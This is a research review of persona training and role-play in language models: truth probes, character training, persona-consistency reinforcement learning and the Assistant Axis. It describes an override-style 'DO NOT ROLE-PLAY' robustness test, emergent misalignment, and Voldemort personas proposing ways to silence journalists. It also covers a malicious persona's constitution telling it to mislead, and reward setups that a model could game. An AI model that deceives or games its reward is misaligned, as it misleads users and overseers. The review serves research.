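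Historical figures suit this question because their beliefs are fairly well known and the model reliably knows which of them turned out to be wrong. The study used ten real people, including Marie Curie and Machiavelli, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. A language model wrote 120 statements of each kind for every persona. The four main kinds, with examples for Darwin, are:

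| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is within the top row, between beliefs from the persona's era (the aether) and falsehoods the persona would reject (the Sun orbiting the Earth). If playing Darwin only made a model more tolerant of false statements in general, its tolerance should increase equally for both.

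### How a truth probe works

A truth probe predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. The study follows Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, who trained such probes on simple, uncontroversial statements:

1. Give the model statements known to be true or false, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan."
2. Record the activations at the end of each statement.
3. Find a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest choice is the average for true statements minus the average for false ones, θ = μ(true) − μ(false).
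4. Score a new statement with activations h by calculating θ · h. A higher score puts it closer to the true statements.

The historical study trained its probes on 800 true and 800 false statements. It used logistic regression to find the direction, choosing the weights that best predicted the labels.

A probe like this could detect familiar wording instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark therefore included negated statements, in which likely text is often false. For example, the model they tested gave "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". They also altered activations along the truth direction and got models to treat false statements as true, which suggests that models use this direction, at least for simple facts.

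In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation for why a model trained to predict text has a truth direction. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, tracking whether the preceding text is true helps a model predict what comes next. They trained a very small model on text with this pattern, and it developed a truth direction.

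Raw probe scores are hard to compare between models, so the historical study puts them on a common scale:

calibrated score = (s − F) / (T − F),

where s is the statement's raw score, and F and T are the average raw scores of known false and known true statements. A typical falsehood scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1. As an invented example, let F be −3 and T be 5. If the raw score of the aether statement rises from −2.2 to −1.8 after training, its calibrated score rises from 0.10 to 0.15, a lift of 0.05.

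### Four ways to turn a model into Darwin

The researchers used four methods to give the model a persona. They prompted it with a description of the character's era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge. They gave it up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life without naming the character. They fine-tuned it on 300 answers in the character's voice. The fourth method was Open Character Training, a longer procedure designed to change a model's default character.

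On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompted model identified itself as the character every time, and the fine-tuned model did so 98 percent of the time. With 32 examples in context, the model did so only 50 percent of the time, because it often recognised famous people but not obscure ones. An LLM judge also scored answers to open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted the character. The average score was 87 with fine-tuning, 59 with prompting and 30 with examples in context.

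### Open Character Training

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open version of a kind of training that AI companies use to shape their assistants. They tested it on 11 assistant personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. The procedure has three stages:

1. **Writing a constitution.** A person writes about ten statements in the first person. The humorous persona's constitution says, for example, that it is comfortable joking about its own imperfections.
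2. **Distillation.** A larger "teacher" model answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The model in training answers the same prompts without it. Direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training, then makes the teacher's replies more likely and the model's own ordinary replies less likely.
3. **Introspection.** The partly trained model writes 10,000 texts about itself, such as letters to its earlier self and encyclopedia-style biographies. It also holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tune it on all of this text.

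The last stage is meant to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. When Maiya and colleagues trained Llama to be nonchalant, it wrote in its biography that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

The training examples in the second stage omit the constitution, so the model must learn to show the character without a prompt describing it. For the historical figures, the researchers wrote constitutions describing each person's voice and worldview. They still supplied the persona prompt when they tested the trained models.

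Maiya and colleagues tested how firmly the character held by adding instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" to 500 requests, then using a separate classifier to predict the persona from each reply. Models that had the persona only in their system prompt often reverted to sounding like ordinary assistants. Steering preserved the persona well in two of the three models but poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B, and character training did best on average.

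In a second test, the original model answered a request in its usual manner, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more." The table shows how well the classifier recognised the persona in the second reply. The F1 score combines the share of cases the classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
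|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

An LLM judge also rated the character-trained replies more coherent than steered ones in 78 to 94 percent of comparisons. The loving persona and one devoted to human flourishing did about as well as the original models on most standard benchmarks. The malicious persona did worse, perhaps because its constitution included instructions to mislead people.

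These tests measure voice more than conviction, since a classifier can recognise sarcasm without any information about what the model treats as true. Robustness also has a drawback here, because the test rewards a model for not complying with instructions that a user could reasonably give, such as one asking for a reply in the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

### Whether Darwin defends the aether

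The historical study adapted its tests of conviction from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which implanted false facts in models, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F. In the challenge test, the researchers wrote a belief from the character's era as the character's own statement, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." An LLM judge decided whether the model defended the claim, retracted it or hedged. In a second test, the model answered a question whose answer depended on the claim, and the judge checked whether the model's reasoning was consistent with the claim.

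| Training and model | Defended era beliefs | Reasoned consistently from them |
|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 35% |
| Persona fine-tuning, Qwen 3 8B | 17% | 26% |
| Open Character Training, Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | 70% |
| Open Character Training, Qwen 3 8B | 42% | 54% |

Models given the persona through prompting or examples in context defended its false beliefs even less than fine-tuned models did. The models often retracted the belief in character, so the low figures don't mean that they dropped the persona. When challenged, a fine-tuned Darwin who had asserted that the aether carries light replied that he was no physicist and "ought not to have spoken with such certainty".

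That reply may be good role-play, since Darwin's profile describes him as modest and inclined to hedge, and a naturalist could well defer to experts on the physics of light. But modesty alone can't explain why the fine-tuned Llama characters defended their era's beliefs 65 percent of the time when those beliefs are still true, and only 14 percent of the time when they turned out to be false. The challenge was the same in both cases, so the model's present-day knowledge seems to have affected which claims the characters gave up.

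Slocum and colleagues show that models can do better on such tests. Llama 3.3 70B usually dropped false facts given only in a prompt, but it often maintained them after training on thousands of invented articles and textbooks that treated them as true. Even then, the most blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity, remained fragile. Many beliefs from past eras also contradict basic science, so they may be especially hard to instil.

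Open Character Training also made the models deny facts unknown in the character's era. After training, Llama denied such facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. A history teacher might want this from a model playing Darwin. The denials alone can't show whether the model is playing the character more consistently or has changed what it treats as true.

### What the probes found

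After ordinary persona fine-tuning, the calibrated score of era beliefs rose by only 0.05 on Llama and 0.04 on Qwen. The shifts were larger after Open Character Training, at 0.124 and 0.089.

For comparison, the researchers also trained models on bad medical advice. Such narrow training can make a model malicious in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the Llama version, false statements that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The model defended false statements from a wider set of topics 56 percent of the time.

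These figures are less comparable than they look. The 0.05 is the rise in era beliefs alone. The 0.124 is the rise in era beliefs minus the change in falsehoods the character would reject, and it comes from layer 30 of the model's 80 layers, while the 0.28 comes from layer 56. The paper also gives results for layer 56 that subtract the change in comparison statements for all three kinds of training:

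| Training, Llama 3.3 70B | Shift relative to comparison statements |
|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | −0.03 |
| Open Character Training | +0.20 |
| Bad medical advice | +0.27 |

On this comparison, character training looks much closer to emergent misalignment than to ordinary fine-tuning. Layer 56 is also the better layer to examine, because a probe trained on plain text still worked there for separating true from false statements in a chat, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30.

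The size of the shift also depends on the probe. Training can rotate the direction that separates true from false, so the researchers trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. For Open Character Training, they also tried the original probe in two ways:

| Probe | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| New probe for the trained model | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Original probe and original scale | 0.04 | 0.05 |
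| Original probe, with 0 and 1 reset for the trained model | 0.39 | 0.08 |

All six results are positive, which is evidence that the shift is real, but the Llama estimates differ almost tenfold. On uncalibrated scores from the original probe, ordinary fine-tuning increased the score of era beliefs relative to other statements more than character training did (0.93 versus 0.56). A relative increase can occur even when all scores fall. With a persona prompt, for example, scores fell for every kind of statement, including plain truths, but least for era beliefs.

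In the fine-tuned Llama models, a statement's probe score correlated only weakly (0.21) with whether the model defended that statement in the challenge test. The models defended about 27 percent of statements with a fairly high score and 7 percent of those with a fairly low score.

The models trained on bad medical advice defended false claims at high rates even on harmless topics, where the probe scores had barely changed. Some of this behavior probably has little to do with what the models represent as true.

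### Taking on a character without its values

A model can also claim to be a character without acting on the character's values. In June 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues released *Personascope*, a set of 30 tests that measures the two separately, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Persona-adoption depth is how fully a model speaks as the character and how well it keeps doing so under pressure, such as when the user asks it to step out of any role. Value drift is how far the persona changes the model's behaviour on questions about harm and morality.

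Researchers used several methods to make GPT-4.1 take on the character of Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. The resulting versions gave much the same answer about who they were, but their answers differed when a user asked how a leader could silence critical journalists.

| How the model became Voldemort | Depth | Value drift | Reply about the journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in context | 0.48 | 0.09 | Refuses |
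| Fine-tuning, with a tag that switches the persona on | 0.59 | 0.09 | Suggests restrictive laws and criminal charges |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 | Suggests finding compromising secrets |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 | Suggests turning the public against them |

A prompt that said only "You are Lord Voldemort" still gave a depth of 0.85, but value drift fell to 0.18. Voldemort's values seem to have appeared in the replies in large part because of the instruction to answer in character.

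Other personas were deep and harmless. A GPT-4o persona called Spiral, which speaks in a mystical voice, reached a depth of 0.81 and refused all 40 harmful requests. The Marie Curie persona also showed deep adoption and almost no value drift. But five of the six parts of the drift score measure harmful or misaligned behaviour, so the score can't show whether Curie's own outlook affected the answers. It also wouldn't detect whether a Darwin persona had come to treat the aether as real.

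Depth also varied by model. With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.96 as Voldemort, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.35. Claude rarely refused the identity questions outright, but it kept more of its assistant persona when it answered.

A reader of the *Personascope* post doubted that a short prompt could produce as deep a persona as fine-tuning, citing Maiya and colleagues' finding that prompted personas break easily. The reader also suggested that larger models might follow system prompts better, which is plausible because Maiya and colleagues' models had at most 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuning in *Personascope* was also simpler than Open Character Training, and "depth" in *Personascope* is mostly about identity. In the historical study, prompting also reliably gave the characters an identity, but it didn't make them defend their beliefs.

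Berczi and colleagues describe *Personascope* as a work in progress. Most configurations had only eight samples per test, and the wording of a question could change the result. One model gave the expected answer 80 percent of the time to a leading question about the persona's relationship to the assistant, but never gave it when they asked an open question instead. The published scores use the open versions.

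### From a probe score to a belief

A truth probe shows only that the activations contain information that separates the true statements it is given from the false ones. That information may be about truth or about something that usually accompanies truth.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this with personas who reject established facts, including an astronomer who thinks the Sun circles the Earth. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them in character and half from the ordinary assistant. Then they placed both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt, so that a probe couldn't identify the false ones from the prompt alone.

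Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe much like the one in the historical study scored 0.61. It may have done badly partly because they chose the layer differently. The historical study found that such probes work in chats only at deeper layers.

In another test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. One answer was correct but in round brackets, "(13)", and the other was wrong but in the required format, "[11]". On questions like this, the probe scored 0.07, so it nearly always ranked the wrong answer higher. It seems to have tracked compliance with instructions more than truth. In a role-play, a claim that suits the character also complies with the instructions, so the probe could rate beliefs from the character's era as more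 true than the model represents them to be.

The historical study partly addresses this worry. The direction that separates era beliefs from falsehoods the persona would reject is almost at right angles to the truth direction. When the researchers removed this era-belief direction from the activations, most of the shift after Open Character Training remained. The probe is therefore less likely to have been detecting only what Darwin would say, but it could still have been detecting compliance with instructions in general.

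Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on additional examples in which the prompt demanded a wrong answer. It scored 0.98 even with the persona prompt in place. This weakens the case for relying on the older kind of probe, but it supports the historical study's conclusion that a model told to be a medieval physician still represents what its default persona would call true.

They also criticise the historical study for placing statements in the user's message instead of having the model produce them. A model may be in a different state when it reads someone else's claim about the aether than when it makes the claim itself. The historical study reports that scoring the statements as the model's own words made no significant difference.

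Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed a long role-play in which a model talks about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Although their probe was also trained on examples in which the model was told to answer wrongly, it began to score false answers about the conversation's topic above true ones. Its scores for general facts stayed roughly the same.

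When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores flipped back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role-play, because a settled belief would be unlikely to reverse with every change of speaker. A score that moves towards "true" therefore doesn't by itself show a lasting change, and a stable score on general facts doesn't rule out a change on the subject of the conversation.

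What a probe detects also depends on the statements used to train it. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) relays the hypothesis that models represent truth along several directions, some general and others specific to a subject. If so, a probe trained on statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary could miss a change in how a model represents Victorian physics.

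Von Klinski and colleagues tested their better probe only on prompted personas in single exchanges. An obvious next step is to apply it to the character-trained Darwin. If the probe still ranked the aether with ordinary falsehoods, the 62 percent defence rate would look like committed role-play. If it ranked the aether with ordinary truths, even with the persona prompt removed, that would be much stronger evidence that training had changed what the model treats as true.

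## Training a model to stay in character

Open Character Training made a model playing Darwin defend the aether more often than a prompt did, but it trains one character at a time. A developer who needs hundreds of characters can instead train a model to stick to whatever profile it receives. This might be worthwhile because a model playing a patient with depression may otherwise cheer up completely after a few kind words from a therapist. Simulated students can be just as easy to sway. In an earlier project, they readily switched to a learning style that was easier to teach, so a model being trained to teach them could raise its score without teaching any better.

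In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play patients, students and strangers making conversation. Researchers usually train the model playing the therapist or teacher instead, and leave the simulated person unchanged.

### Three measures of consistency

All three measures use an LLM judge, Llama-3.1-70B. The judge's output J(a, b) is 1 if it rates texts a and b as compatible and 0 if it doesn't. P is the profile, r(t) is the character's t-th reply, and T is the number of replies.

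| Measure | What the judge compares | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-line | Each reply with the profile | (1/T) × Σ J(P, r(t)) |
| Line-to-line | Each reply with all the character's earlier ones | (1/(T − 1)) × Σ min J(r(i), r(t)), for i < t |
| Q&A | Answers to K questions about the profile, asked after each reply, with the correct answers | (1/(T × K)) × ΣΣ J(a(k), â(t, k)) |

The second formula takes a minimum, so a reply scores 0 if it conflicts with even one earlier reply. In the third, a(k) is the correct answer to question k, and â(t, k) is the character's answer to that question after reply t.

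One of the characters, Ethan, grew up in Wisconsin and works for a brewery. In a sample conversation, the model playing him generated replies in which he came from the Pacific Northwest, worked in search and rescue, and told a story about a stranded hiker. The judge marked two of his five replies as contradicting the profile, for a prompt-to-line score of 0.6. His line-to-line score could still be perfect, because the invented details agree with one another.

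Abdulhai and colleagues found that as conversations grew longer, Llama and Mistral models scored lower on prompt-to-line consistency (whether a character's lines fit its prompt) but higher on line-to-line consistency (whether the lines fit each other). They suspect that characters who have drifted agree with their own drifted lines, so they used the prompt-to-line score for training.

That score also misses some errors. Ethan's other three replies were about the same invented job, but the judge accepted them because it scores each line without the rest of the conversation, and a job in wilderness education is plausible for an environmentalist.

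### Turning the score into a reward

Three small models first produced about 39,000 lines of dialogue, in conversations of 10 to 60 lines. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate this text, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and training makes those that earn high rewards more likely.

In this set-up, each complete reply is one action, which the model chooses based on the whole conversation so far. The judge scores the reply against the profile, and the score is the reward. For example, a depressed patient who says that life is wonderful after hearing two sympathetic sentences would score 0, while one who thanks the therapist but still expects the worst would score 1. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much each update can change the model.

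The researchers also tried Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains the model on a fixed collection of replies labelled good or bad, without having it hold new conversations. The table shows prompt-to-line scores in new conversations.

| Training | Conversation partners | Students | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
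| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

According to the paper's abstract, inconsistency fell by more than 55 percent. Based on the table, the drop was larger, with the share of contradictory replies falling by 95 percent for conversation partners, 97 percent for students and 72 percent for patients.

Reinforcement learning (PPO) added almost nothing for conversation partners, since imitation alone reached the same score. The other two models that wrote the training conversations were already more consistent in small talk than Llama, so Llama could copy them. For patients, imitation reduced consistency, while PPO improved it greatly. PPO took about 10 hours of training per task, compared with half an hour for imitation.

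Larger models without this training also scored about 0.95 or higher in small talk and when playing students. When playing patients, Llama-3.1-70B scored only 0.64 and Qwen3-32B only 0.46, so training can help most with that role.

Training slowed the patients' drift but didn't stop it. Their score fell from 0.95 in 10-line conversations to 0.88 in 60-line conversations, compared with a fall from 0.74 to 0.57 without training.

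### Whether people agree with the reward

Abdulhai and colleagues had thirty people rate lines of dialogue from 1 to 6 for consistency, and counted ratings of 4 or more as consistent. On the prompt-to-line measure, the judge agreed with people on 75 percent of conversation partners' lines, 90 percent of students' lines and 88 percent of patients' lines. The paper gives different overall averages in its text and its tables, but in both, the judge agreed with people more often than people agreed with one another. The researchers write that human ratings also support the gains from training, but they give no separate scores for this.

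Some of the judge's labels are wrong. The judge was supposed to answer "yes" if a reply contradicted the profile. In one sample conversation, a student who likes to connect ideas from different subjects asks a teacher about Zeus. The judge explained why each of the student's five replies suited the profile, then answered "yes" for three of them, which gave the student a score of 0.4. Training could have raised the student scores partly by teaching the model to write replies that the judge is less likely to mislabel.

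The same judge supplied the reward and the final scores, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would look more consistent than it was.

### Learning from pairs of replies

Preference training can work without scoring every reply, as long as there is a way to produce a better reply and a worse one. *Enhancing Persona Consistency for LLMs' Role-Playing using Persona-Aware Contrastive Learning* (Ji, Lian and colleagues, 2025) produces the worse reply by removing the character's profile.

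The method starts with a prompt that makes the model write and answer five questions about its role before it replies. In one example, the model plays Chen Jinmo, a fishmonger and assassin, and his former boss tells him that a man named Li Hongwei has woken up. The model writes questions about who the boss is, why he would pass on this news and how Chen feels about him. After answering them, it writes that Chen should stay cautious and find out more. Small models often failed to follow this format, so the researchers first trained them on 1,000 examples generated by a GPT model.

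The model then answers the same message twice, once with the profile (y⁺) and once without it (y⁻). Direct preference optimisation trains the model to prefer the first answer by minimising

L = −log σ(β × log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β × log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before this stage, and β sets the strength of the preference. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The prompt x is the same for both answers and includes the profile, so the model learns not to ignore the profile.

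For example, suppose β is 0.1 and training has made y⁺ four times as likely as before and y⁻ half as likely. The number inside σ is 0.1 × (log 4 − log 0.5), or 0.21, and the loss is 0.59, down from 0.69 before training, when both ratios were 1.

The researchers tested the method on CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark with 77 characters. A scoring model rated replies on a five-point scale. The table shows its average rating for character consistency.

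| Model | Prompt only | Supervised fine-tuning | Contrastive learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.80 |
| Qwen-7B | 2.54 | 2.55 | 2.62 |
| CharacterGLM-6B | 1.81 | 1.95 | 2.08 |

The gains are small, and the part of the score that covers gestures and expressions described in brackets fell for all three models. Human evaluators from the company behind the research still preferred the trained Qwen in 303 of 500 comparisons and the original in 60. For Baichuan, the result was closer, at 262 to 195. GPT-4's score rose from 2.70 to 2.79 with the self-questioning prompt alone, so a developer can get some of the benefit without training.

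The method assumes that an answer written with the profile is better than one written without it. *ANIMASK* suggests that this assumption is often wrong, because the models in its stories chose an action that suited the character about three quarters of the time without any persona. When both answers suit the character, the training still penalises the one written without the profile.

*ERABAL* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an older method in which the worse answer was deliberately wrong. GPT-4 altered facts about a character taken from sources such as Wikipedia. It then wrote a question that assumed the altered fact was true, a true answer based on the original fact and a false answer based on the altered one. RoleRef later used similar alterations for its profile conflicts.

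The model first learned to imitate the true answers, then to prefer them to the false ones. It received only a short description of the character, so it couldn't look up the altered fact. Annotators found that 74 percent of the sampled questions hid the false information completely. The rest still served as ordinary role-playing practice.

Tang and colleagues tested the models on 500 dialogues with 90 characters that were not in the training data. For each reply, GPT-4 had to pick which of four characters had given it. It was right 44 percent of the time when the original Baichuan2-13B wrote the replies, and 62 percent of the time after the training. When the model was trained on RoleBench, an ordinary role-play dataset about 20 times as large, the figure was 42 percent.

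These figures show that the replies became more distinctive, but not that the model got better at rejecting false premises. GPT-4 might well recognise a model playing Harry Potter even if it agreed, in Harry's voice, that he had been in Hufflepuff. Another benchmark, WikiRoleEval, tests more directly whether a character declines questions about things it couldn't know, and Baichuan's score on that test rose from 0.72 to 0.88. The training didn't target this kind of question, so some of what the model learned about altered facts seems to have carried over.

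### Reasoning models that forget the role

*Thinking in Character* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which reasoning at length before a reply can pull a model out of character. In attention diversion, the model focuses on the problem in the user's message and neglects its role. In style drift, its reasoning reads like a formal analyst's even when the character is hot-tempered.

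One remedy, role-aware reasoning, has two stages. A larger reasoning model writes the character's thoughts about each message, including what the character feels, what it concludes from its experience and what it wants. Llama-3-8B then learns to imitate these thoughts and the replies that follow from them.

The second stage uses preference pairs that differ in how the character thinks. For a scene that calls for analysis, such as a detective checking an alibi, the character reasons from facts in the preferred example and in a vivid, personal way in the rejected one. The pairs reverse this preference for emotional scenes, such as the detective thinking about a lost love.

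The table compares this method with ordinary role-play training and with plain distillation, in which the small model copies the large one's reasoning without special attention to the role.

| Training | CharacterBench average | SocialBench average | SocialBench memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play examples without reasoning | 3.19 | 57.2 | 62.5 |
| Plain distillation | 3.57 | 61.1 | 52.6 |
| Plain distillation, forced to think longer | 3.05 | 61.5 | 60.8 |
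| Role-aware reasoning | 3.69 | 65.4 | 52.9 |

On CharacterBench, most of the gain came from learning to reason, and thinking in character added another 0.12 points. More thinking of the wrong kind seems to pull a model further from its role. Forcing the model to keep thinking, by replacing the end of its reasoning with words such as "wait", lowered one measure of how well characters matched their described attributes from 4.14 to 2.58.

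Both stages seem necessary. Without the in-character thoughts, the CharacterBench average was 3.49, lower than with plain distillation. Recall of long conversations, as tested by SocialBench, also got worse with plain distillation, so the loss probably comes from learning to copy reasoning rather than from the role-aware part.

### Relabelling the conversation

Two models talking to each other are prone to echoing. For example, customer agents began to talk like sellers. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) traced part of the problem to the labels in the transcript and corrected it without training.

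A chat model learns in training to distinguish user messages from assistant messages and to write the assistant's. If two models share one labelled transcript, the labels will be wrong for at least one of them. A model playing a client may then find the adviser's messages labelled as the assistant's and continue giving advice. In one example, a client who felt overwhelmed by financial planning asked for help, got a suggestion and then asked the adviser, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?"

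SPASM stores each message with the name of its speaker and prepares a separate copy of the conversation for each model:

| Who wrote the message | Label in the client's copy | Label in the adviser's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Self | Partner |
| Adviser | Partner | Self |

Relabelling the transcript leaves the wording and order of the messages unchanged. Luo and Laban tested nine pairings of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. Human annotators found echoing in 9 to 82 percent of conversations with an ordinary transcript, depending on the pairing, and in none with a relabelled one. An LLM judge still flagged 3 to 24 percent of the relabelled conversations, so the rate is zero only if the annotators were right and the judge was wrong.

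To measure drift, Luo and Laban asked the client the same three questions before and during the conversation, such as how it copes with stress. The drift score is

drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A(0)), E(A(t))),

where A(0) is the first answer, A(t) is the answer at turn t, and E converts an answer into an embedding. Relabelling reduced drift significantly in eight of nine comparisons, though only by 0.008 to 0.042. The effect on echoing is far more impressive.

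Developers who already swap the labels for each speaker would probably gain less from the method. It also helps little when a character talks to a human, because the usual labels are already correct in that case.

### What the methods reward and what they cost

| Method | What it optimises | Test on new material | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | Replies that a judge finds compatible with the profile | New conversations with existing personas | Almost no change in following general instructions |
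| Contrastive learning | Answers written with the profile over answers without it | 17 characters kept out of training | Average knowledge steady, one science test down 4 points |
| ERABAL | True answers over answers that accept an altered fact | 90 new characters, and questions beyond a character's knowledge | Lower ratings for communication and empathy |
| Role-aware reasoning | In-character thoughts in a style that suits the scene | Two separate role-play benchmarks | Worse memory of long conversations |
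| SPASM | Nothing, since it only changes labels | New personas in nine pairings of models | None, since the model stays the same |

The measured declines in other abilities are mostly small, but the studies tested different abilities. After reinforcement learning, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, fell from 22.9 to 22.5 percent. With ERABAL, Baichuan's empathy rating fell from 2.97 to 2.76 and its communication rating from 2.66 to 2.25. Tang and colleagues suggest that a model may become less empathetic as it becomes more like a particular person. They also warn that training on so many trick questions could make it less adaptable.

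The evidence that contrastive learning helps with new characters is weaker than it looks. Ji and colleagues report that the method helped with the 17 characters kept out of training. But the scores they give for the untrained models on these characters are identical to those models' scores on all 77 characters, so the trained and untrained models may have been compared on different sets of dialogues.

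ERABAL comes closest to testing a kind of contradiction that was absent from training. The reinforcement learning study doesn't show whether a model that keeps playing a depressed patient through 60 lines of sympathy would also stay in character if the therapist called it a chatbot. Developers who expect several kinds of contradiction would need to test each one, or use a method, such as representation editing, that acts only when it detects a conflict.

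### When a patient should get better

A realistic patient eventually responds to therapy, but doesn't recover after two kind sentences. The reward in the reinforcement learning study doesn't easily distinguish sudden recovery from slow progress, because the judge compares each reply with the original profile without the preceding conversation.

In one sample conversation, Henry is a construction manager who hides his frustration behind jokes and thinks talking about feelings is a waste of time. He brushes the therapist off for four replies, but the therapist keeps asking, and he finally admits he is afraid people will find out he isn't as put together as he pretends to be. The judge marked this reply as inconsistent, though many therapists would call it progress. Training with this reward would therefore teach the model to stop Henry from opening up.

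Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes in a character. There is little evidence on how rigid the simulated patients became after training. GPT-4o-mini rated ten conversations for each task and gave the patients 40 percent for adaptivity, compared with 72 percent for conversation partners and 75 percent for students. But the researchers didn't publish ratings for the untrained model, so the low figure may reflect the difficulty of playing a patient rather than the effect of training.

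The study's purpose is to simulate people for training other models, and rigidity would matter for that use. A counsellor model that practised only on patients who never improve would get no signal that good counselling works. However, a steady patient is an advantage in an exam.

The other methods carry less of this risk. ERABAL trains a character to hold on to facts about its past, which a conversation shouldn't change. In contrastive learning, the preferred answer is based on both the profile and the conversation, so it can include changes the conversation has caused. SPASM doesn't reward consistency, but its drift score counts every change as a fault, so a client who arrives anxious and leaves with a workable plan would score worse than one who learned nothing.

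The reward would work better if the judge read the whole conversation and checked whether something in it explains the change. The model would then get the reward for having Henry open up if the therapist has earned his trust, and for keeping him guarded if they have only discussed the weather.

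## Keeping the assistant's own character steady

Most people who use a language model never assign it a character, but it plays one anyway. *Alignment*, the web page of Anthropic's alignment team, lists developing "the ideal persona" for Claude as part of the team's work. This default persona comes from training and needs no description in the prompt, so a developer can't strengthen it by moving a description closer to the reply. Some conversations still cause a model to depart from it.

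### Finding the assistant among other characters

To build the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates the default assistant from other characters, Lu and colleagues used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. With five system prompts for each role, that made 1,200 replies per role. The researchers discarded replies that showed too little of the role and averaged the activations of the rest. They also collected replies to the same questions without a system prompt, or with a neutral one such as "You are a large language model". The axis is

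v = a(default) − (1/n) × [a(1) + a(2) + … + a(n)],

where a(default) is the average activation of the default assistant and a(1) to a(n) are the averages for the roles that the model fully adopted. The dot product of a reply's activations with v gives its position on the axis, and a higher value means a more assistant-like reply.

Subtracting the average of all other characters from any one character would also produce a direction, so the formula doesn't show that the assistant is special. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the role vectors differ most, gives better evidence. The first component closely resembled the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in each model's middle layer. The default assistant was 3 percent of the range away from one end of that component, but at least 27 percent away from either end of each of the next nine.

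Lu and colleagues also steered two models that had not been post-trained and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant, the models more often answered as therapists or consultants and less often as speakers with a religious purpose. The assistant character therefore seems to draw on helpful people described in the pre-training text and to gain other associations, such as being an AI, later.

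### Which messages move a model

Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, with one of three frontier models playing the user. The models being tested moved further from the assistant character in therapy-like and philosophical conversations than in coding and writing. The researchers then looked at which messages came before the most and least assistant-like replies.

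| Messages that keep a model near the assistant | Messages that move it away |
|---|---|
| Asking for a short checklist | Pressing the model to stop "performing" its constraints |
| Asking a technical question about a calculation | Asking what the air tastes like when the tokens run out |
| Asking for a less buzzword-heavy edit | Asking for prose in a rougher, more ironic voice |
| Asking how to set up a software test | Confiding that one's hands shook badly in a pottery class |

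The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the position of the model's next reply, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what the user just said. This differs from the gradual fading of assigned characters, and it means a model can recover.

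In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker who helped with insider trading, and its replies started far from the assistant end. They moved back toward it after the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, although it had answered the earlier unethical requests every time.

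A conversation can still get steadily worse, because the model's replies influence what the user writes next. If a lonely user gets an intimate answer, their next message may well be more intimate.

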